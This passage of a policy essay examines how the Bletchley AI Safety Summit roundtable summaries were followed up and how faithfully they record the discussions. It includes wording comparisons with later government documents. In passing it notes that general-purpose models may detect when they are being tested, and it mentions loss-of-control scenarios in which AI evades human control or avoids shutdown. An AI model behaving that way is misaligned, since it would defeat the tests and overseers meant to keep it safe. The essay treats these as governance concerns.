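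Getting politicians to use the report has been harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the Paris summit's organisers relegated discussion of it to "a back room", and that speakers there dismissed existential risk as science fiction. A year later, Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who had chaired the loss-of-control roundtable, raised a related problem on a panel about the 2026 edition. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) warned that her fellow ministers in South-East Asia would lose interest if the conversation felt too theoretical, and suggested starting with problems they already faced, such as abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks.

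The second priority was partly met by the deadline, but only among allies. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to work together on tests, standards and research, and Britain announced a similar partnership with Canada in May. By early 2025, the United States chaired a network of such institutes. China had set up its own safety association, with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai, and its experts came to Paris to call for cooperation.

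But the US vice president, JD Vance, told the same summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed its final statement. Britain explained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The two countries had been among the main supporters of the path that Cuéllar's participants thought the world had chosen, but they no longer backed it, at least at the summits. Individual institutes continued to do technical work together, which is useful but falls well short of a common approach to evaluation.

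Progress on the third priority has been slowest, and nobody can say precisely how much remains to be done because the participants set no measure of inequality. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme at Bletchley to support responsible AI in Africa. All 193 United Nations member states first met to negotiate AI governance at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. The Bletchley Declaration had included 28 countries.

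In Geneva, nearly three years after the roundtable, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that more than 20 countries had backed a network to help developing countries build AI skills. He was also about to propose a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund was the main instrument for sharing the benefits of AI, but it was still only a recommendation. Guterres called public support for developing countries "a rounding error" next to private spending on AI infrastructure.

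Britain may make the next attempt at a wider agreement. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) announced that the prime minister has made AI a central focus of the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The MPs' committee is already collecting evidence on whether the UK could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

### Roundtable 8: what scientists should do

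According to the UK government's summary, participants at the table chaired by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, called for a lot of research on new architectures (the basic designs of AI systems) that would be "safe by design", drawing on safety engineering. They also wanted "non-removable off switches" and stressed how uncertain everyone was.

Researchers have not replaced the models of 2023 with a design that is safe in this sense. In Singapore, scientists, companies and government institutes have since agreed on research priorities, called the Singapore Consensus, first in 2025 and again in July 2026. The 2025 edition had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13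 countries, adds a fourth part on helping society withstand failures and misuse. The contributors added it because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Safer design remains on the agenda, but presumably few of them expect it to solve the problem by itself.

An off switch that nobody can remove is also hard to build, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can change the software around it, including any switch. The day after the roundtable, summit participants discussed a narrower version, an "infallible off-switch" for AI used in critical infrastructure. That is more realistic, because the operator of a system such as a power grid controls the machines and can design them to work without the AI.

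For AI agents, Casper and Mindermann include "interruptibility", the ability to stop an agent while it is working, among ten principles for managing risk. The technical ability to stop a system is different from the legal power to order that it be stopped. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords asked the British government for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch", Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Two months later, the MPs' committee still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as a gap.

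McLean's table also concluded that the burden of proof on safety "should remain with the vendors of AI", and that scientists should design the tests that would demonstrate it to policymakers. On the second day of the summit, some participants went further, suggesting that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The model would then have to pass through a series of "gates" before release.

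The argument for this is that developers know most about their products and profit from them, while users can hardly test them. Teo made the same point in February 2026 with the example of an IKEA sofa, which customers can trust because the company has already tested it by having it jumped on thousands of times. But nobody yet has an equivalent test for a general-purpose model, which people can use in countless ways and which may be able to detect when it is being tested. A strict rule could therefore block safe models, or let dangerous ones through because they passed a poor test.

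Practice has moved some way towards the roundtable's position. Anthropic, for example, has published a risk report. But British law does not require developers to produce one, and Reynolds has now ruled out even requiring independent testing. Casper and Mindermann point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and conclude that better science will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use it.

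The participants also promised to "gather together" a list of open research questions. They wanted it to draw on social science as well as computing, and to focus on the most important questions while keeping research varied. The government's account of the whole summit, published the next day, contains no such list, and no later list from the roundtable seems to exist. The questions may have remained in someone's notes or been used in other work without acknowledgement.

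Others have since produced their own lists. The British institute (UK AISI) released a research agenda in May 2025, and its alignment team keeps a running list of open problems for researchers in fields such as theoretical computer science. The Singapore Consensus comes closest to what the roundtable described, because it is international and sets priorities across the field. It also involved some of the same people, as Yi Zeng took part in the 2025 edition and Finlay contributed to the 2026 one. But it grew out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, and nothing connects it to the promise made at McLean's roundtable.

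## How faithful a record of the discussions are the summaries?

Judging by what participants reported afterwards, the summaries give a fair idea of what the eight groups discussed and the general direction of their views. They are much less reliable on how much people agreed, and almost useless for finding out who thought what.

### What the paper leaves out

The UK government left out the names of speakers and drafters, who sat at which table, and how many people supported each point. The word "agreement" occurs once, under the roundtable on developers. There are also few signs of disagreement. The entry on developers mentions a "continuing debate" about scaling up models, the entry on loss of control mentions an "active discussion among AI researchers", and two tables wanted more discussion of open models. The other four entries contain no sign of any objection. Many points begin with "we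 need", and "we" could mean the whole table, most of it, the chair or humanity.

It often matters who made a point, and the paper does not identify who said at Michelle Donelan's roundtable that company policies do not replace regulation. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar point in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, calling such policies "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". If a company made the point at Donelan's table, it was a concession by those whom governments would regulate, but if ministers made it, the companies may have resisted.

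Reporters could not supply what the summaries leave out. They were kept to a media centre in a separate building and, according to UKTN (2023), had only a few short interviews and off-the-record question sessions. The summaries can therefore be checked only against what participants chose to say in public.

### How The National misread it

The format can easily mislead people. McElroy's *Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National on 2 November, correctly introduced a set of passages as summaries of the panels, but then quoted them as the spoken words of five chairs: Josephine Teo, Angela McLean, Yi Zeng, François-Philippe Champagne and Marietje Schaake.

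Other reporters recorded what Zeng did say. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from Linux and BSD, two free operating systems, and wondered whether "the paradigm for open source can continue" with large AI models. In the newspaper, he says flatly that it is "impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released". A chair may also have read out some of the official text, but the speech and the document clearly differ in tone.

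McElroy also mistakenly attributed to the Bletchley Declaration a sentence from Donelan's roundtable about developers' "unique responsibility" to support safety research and share data on how people use their systems. The Declaration's passage on developers gives them "a particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe and encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harm, but it does not mention data on use. McElroy therefore presented one point from an unattributed discussion as the agreed position of 28 countries and the European Union. The article also placed the roundtables "during the creation of the declaration", although, as TIME reported, the government had announced the Declaration at the start of the day.

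### What participants remembered

The chairs' livestream at the end of the first day is the closest thing to a second record of the discussions. According to Computer Weekly, McLean said she had left inclusion until last "because it's the most important" and that it had come up repeatedly in other people's discussions. She wanted more people to have a say in AI, to do research on it and to benefit from it, and wanted decision-makers to listen to the public instead of just consulting it. The last point under her table covers most of this but doesn't call it the most important, so its position makes it look like an afterthought. Tino Cuéllar, reporting on the international table, warned against AI becoming "a province in the Global North". The published version lists sharing the benefits in ways that narrow global inequalities as a priority, which is milder and does not identify who has the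 advantage.

The paper also contains milder criticism of companies than at least one minister voiced. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told reporters that the companies' accounts of their safety policies were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She said that many attendees from governments, research institutes and campaign groups thought the policies were not good enough. According to the paper, participants at Donelan's table saw "significant progress" but wanted more. Van Huffelen may have been describing another table, and the government had little reason to suppress the criticism. Rishi Sunak himself used the homework image in a remark quoted by the researcher Lulu Shi in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023).

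Van Huffelen described one dispute that the summaries omit. Companies wanted more time to test their models before governments regulated them, but they also wanted to put the models on the market because they thought only ordinary users could test them properly. Participants at Zeng's table concluded that testing must be rigorous and take place "in secure conditions", and their entry gives no sign of disagreement. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative on AI, confirmed to Computer Weekly that some people had put "tough questions" to the companies, but the paper includes neither the questions nor the answers.

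The summaries seem to play down the competition over which body should lead international cooperation. Margetts heard people argue for at least eight organisations to lead, among them the UN, its cultural agency UNESCO, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and thought that real cooperation would mean choosing among them. The summary of Cuéllar's roundtable avoids that choice by saying that the priorities "can be taken forward in a range of multilateral fora". Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, wrote in the University of Oxford's collection of comments that it was still unclear which bodies would, or should, try to build a consensus on international standards and oversight.

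In an article for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin described "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" between three camps. Some people feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Others, prominently Meta's representatives, were optimistic and thought the downsides fairly mild. Martin put himself in a middle group that sees AI as a series of separate security problems, all manageable with enough thought. The summaries' division into eight topics hides this disagreement. The threat to humanity is under one table and the threat to democracy is under another, so rival opinions about what matters most look like two items on a shared agenda. The optimists' view is the hardest to find, because apart from the assurance that current models are not an existential risk, none of the four entries on risk includes the view that people were exaggerating the dangers.

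The summaries seem accurate in omitting job losses. Cuéllar remembered some delegates raising disruption to the labour market, which is compatible with Schaake's memory that the subject barely came up. The absence of military AI is more puzzling, because Cuéllar listed the spread of lethal autonomous weapons among the issues on which delegates largely agreed, yet no table's entry mentions it. According to ITPro, Zeng argued in his closing remarks that national safety institutes were not enough and called for an international "AI safety network". Governments later set one up, but the points under his table do not include the idea. It may have been Zeng's own proposal and not the table's, which raises the question of how much of the paper is the chairs' opinion.

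Participants' memories need checking too. A week after the summit, Cuéllar wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the joint commitment to test models before release, but none of them is on the list of participants that the UK government published with the testing plan. He had probably confused the commitment with the Bletchley Declaration, even though his organisation, Carnegie, took part in the final closed session with Sunak. The summaries at least date from the day of the discussions.

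### Who was at the tables

Even a complete record would have included only the views of people the government had invited. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked in TIME why a supposedly global conversation included mostly American and British civil society groups. Marda added that most of the important decisions were opaque to them "even though we are in the room". Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation" but welcomed what looked like a late decision to discuss nearer-term risks. Van Huffelen wanted trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

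Two of the chairs were happier. Schaake had spoken to a wide variety of civil society representatives, considered them a key part of the meeting and thought the programme left plenty of room for present-day risks. Rebecca Finlay, writing for Partnership on AI, praised the "remarkable civil society contingent" and the presence of governments that rarely attend such meetings, but said these events always reminded her of "who is not in the room". As chairs, both had more influence on the day than most delegates, so it is not surprising that they felt heard. Their accounts do not really contradict Marda's, since campaigners can speak freely at a roundtable and still come mainly from two countries and have no part in the decisions. The paper's calls to "hear from the public" also came from invited participants at a closed event.

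### A sentence from an earlier government report

At least one sentence in the paper predates the summit. The summary of Teo's roundtable on loss of control contains a sentence nearly identical to one in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which McLean's office, the UK Government Office for Science, published on 25 October.

| Part of the passage | Government Office for Science, 25 October | Roundtable 3, 1 November |
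|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Given the significant uncertainty, there is" | "There is currently" |
| Claim | "insufficient evidence to rule out that future Frontier AI" | The same words |
| Condition | "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled" | The same words |
| Threat | "could pose an existential threat" | The same words |
| Next sentence | "However, many experts see this as highly unlikely." | "This question is an active discussion among AI researchers." |

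Twenty words in a row are the same, including a condition with three parts in the same order. People rarely reproduce that much from memory, so whoever wrote the entry almost certainly had the report, or notes based on it, in front of them. The report was an annex to the UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper, which officials wrote to inform the summit, so any delegate could have had a copy. An official may have drafted the point in advance, Teo's staff may have taken it from her briefing, or someone may have read it out and persuaded the table. The match therefore does not show that the British government wrote the entry, or that the participants never discussed the claim. The matching text is also only one sentence in a paper of about fifty points. McLean's table called AI safety a "sociotechnical challenge", as the annex does, but the phrase is too common to prove copying.

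The omitted sentence matters more than the one that was kept. The UK government's scientists had consulted over 50 experts, and explained that AI systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off before they could threaten humanity's existence. Teo's entry does say it is "unclear" whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evades human control. But "unclear" is less reassuring than "highly unlikely", and the entry's next point is the possible pause in development. Readers who knew that many experts thought the threat remote would probably have wanted a stronger argument for a pause. The participants may have disagreed with the experts, or a drafter may have been short of space.

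### What changed a day later

The Summit Chair's Summary, which the UK government published the next day, changed or omitted several of the most striking points from the roundtables.

| Subject | Chairs' summaries, 1 November | Summit Chair's Summary, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, human rights and equality | Risks "are an existential threat" | "Suggestions" that risks may pose "an urgent threat" |
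| Company policies | "Just the baseline"; governments need to regulate | Voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course" |
| Burden of proof | "Should remain with the vendors of AI" | In certain circumstances, governments might presume a model dangerous until proven safe |
| Off switch | "Non-removable off switches" | An "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure and similar uses |
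| Pause | "Potentially even a pause in, some aspects" of development | Not mentioned |

Participants at Schaake's table had stated the threat to democracy as a fact, but a day later the UK government's document described it only as something that people had suggested. The later document does not use the word "existential". It also says that participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability, the subjects of the first three tables on risk, as "particularly pressing". It describes the fourth table's subject separately, under wider societal issues, although the day-one paper had not ranked the four.

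The new versions of the burden of proof and the off switch may be separate proposals rather than rewrites. They come from a list of eight "more ambitious policies" for future summits, which covers both days, so different people may have proposed them on 2 November. This cannot explain why the pause appears nowhere in the document, since participants at Teo's table had raised it on 1 November and the government had published it. The second set of roundtable summaries, which the UK government published on 3 November, does not mention the pause either.

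A pause would have been awkward for the hosts. TIME reported that on the eve of the summit, Donelan told technology executives that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". But officials did not hide the proposal for a pause, since a footnote in the Summit Chair's Summary refers readers to the paper that contains it.

The later document shows disagreement better. In it, the UK government used phrases such as "multiple participants suggested" and "several attendees raised", which give a rough idea of how much support a proposal had, and acknowledged "a range of views" about which risks should come first. The day-one paper shows support and disagreement less clearly, but is probably closer to what the roundtables produced. The government published points about a possible pause and an existential threat to democracy, though neither suited it, which is the best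 evidence that officials did not edit the chairs' points heavily.
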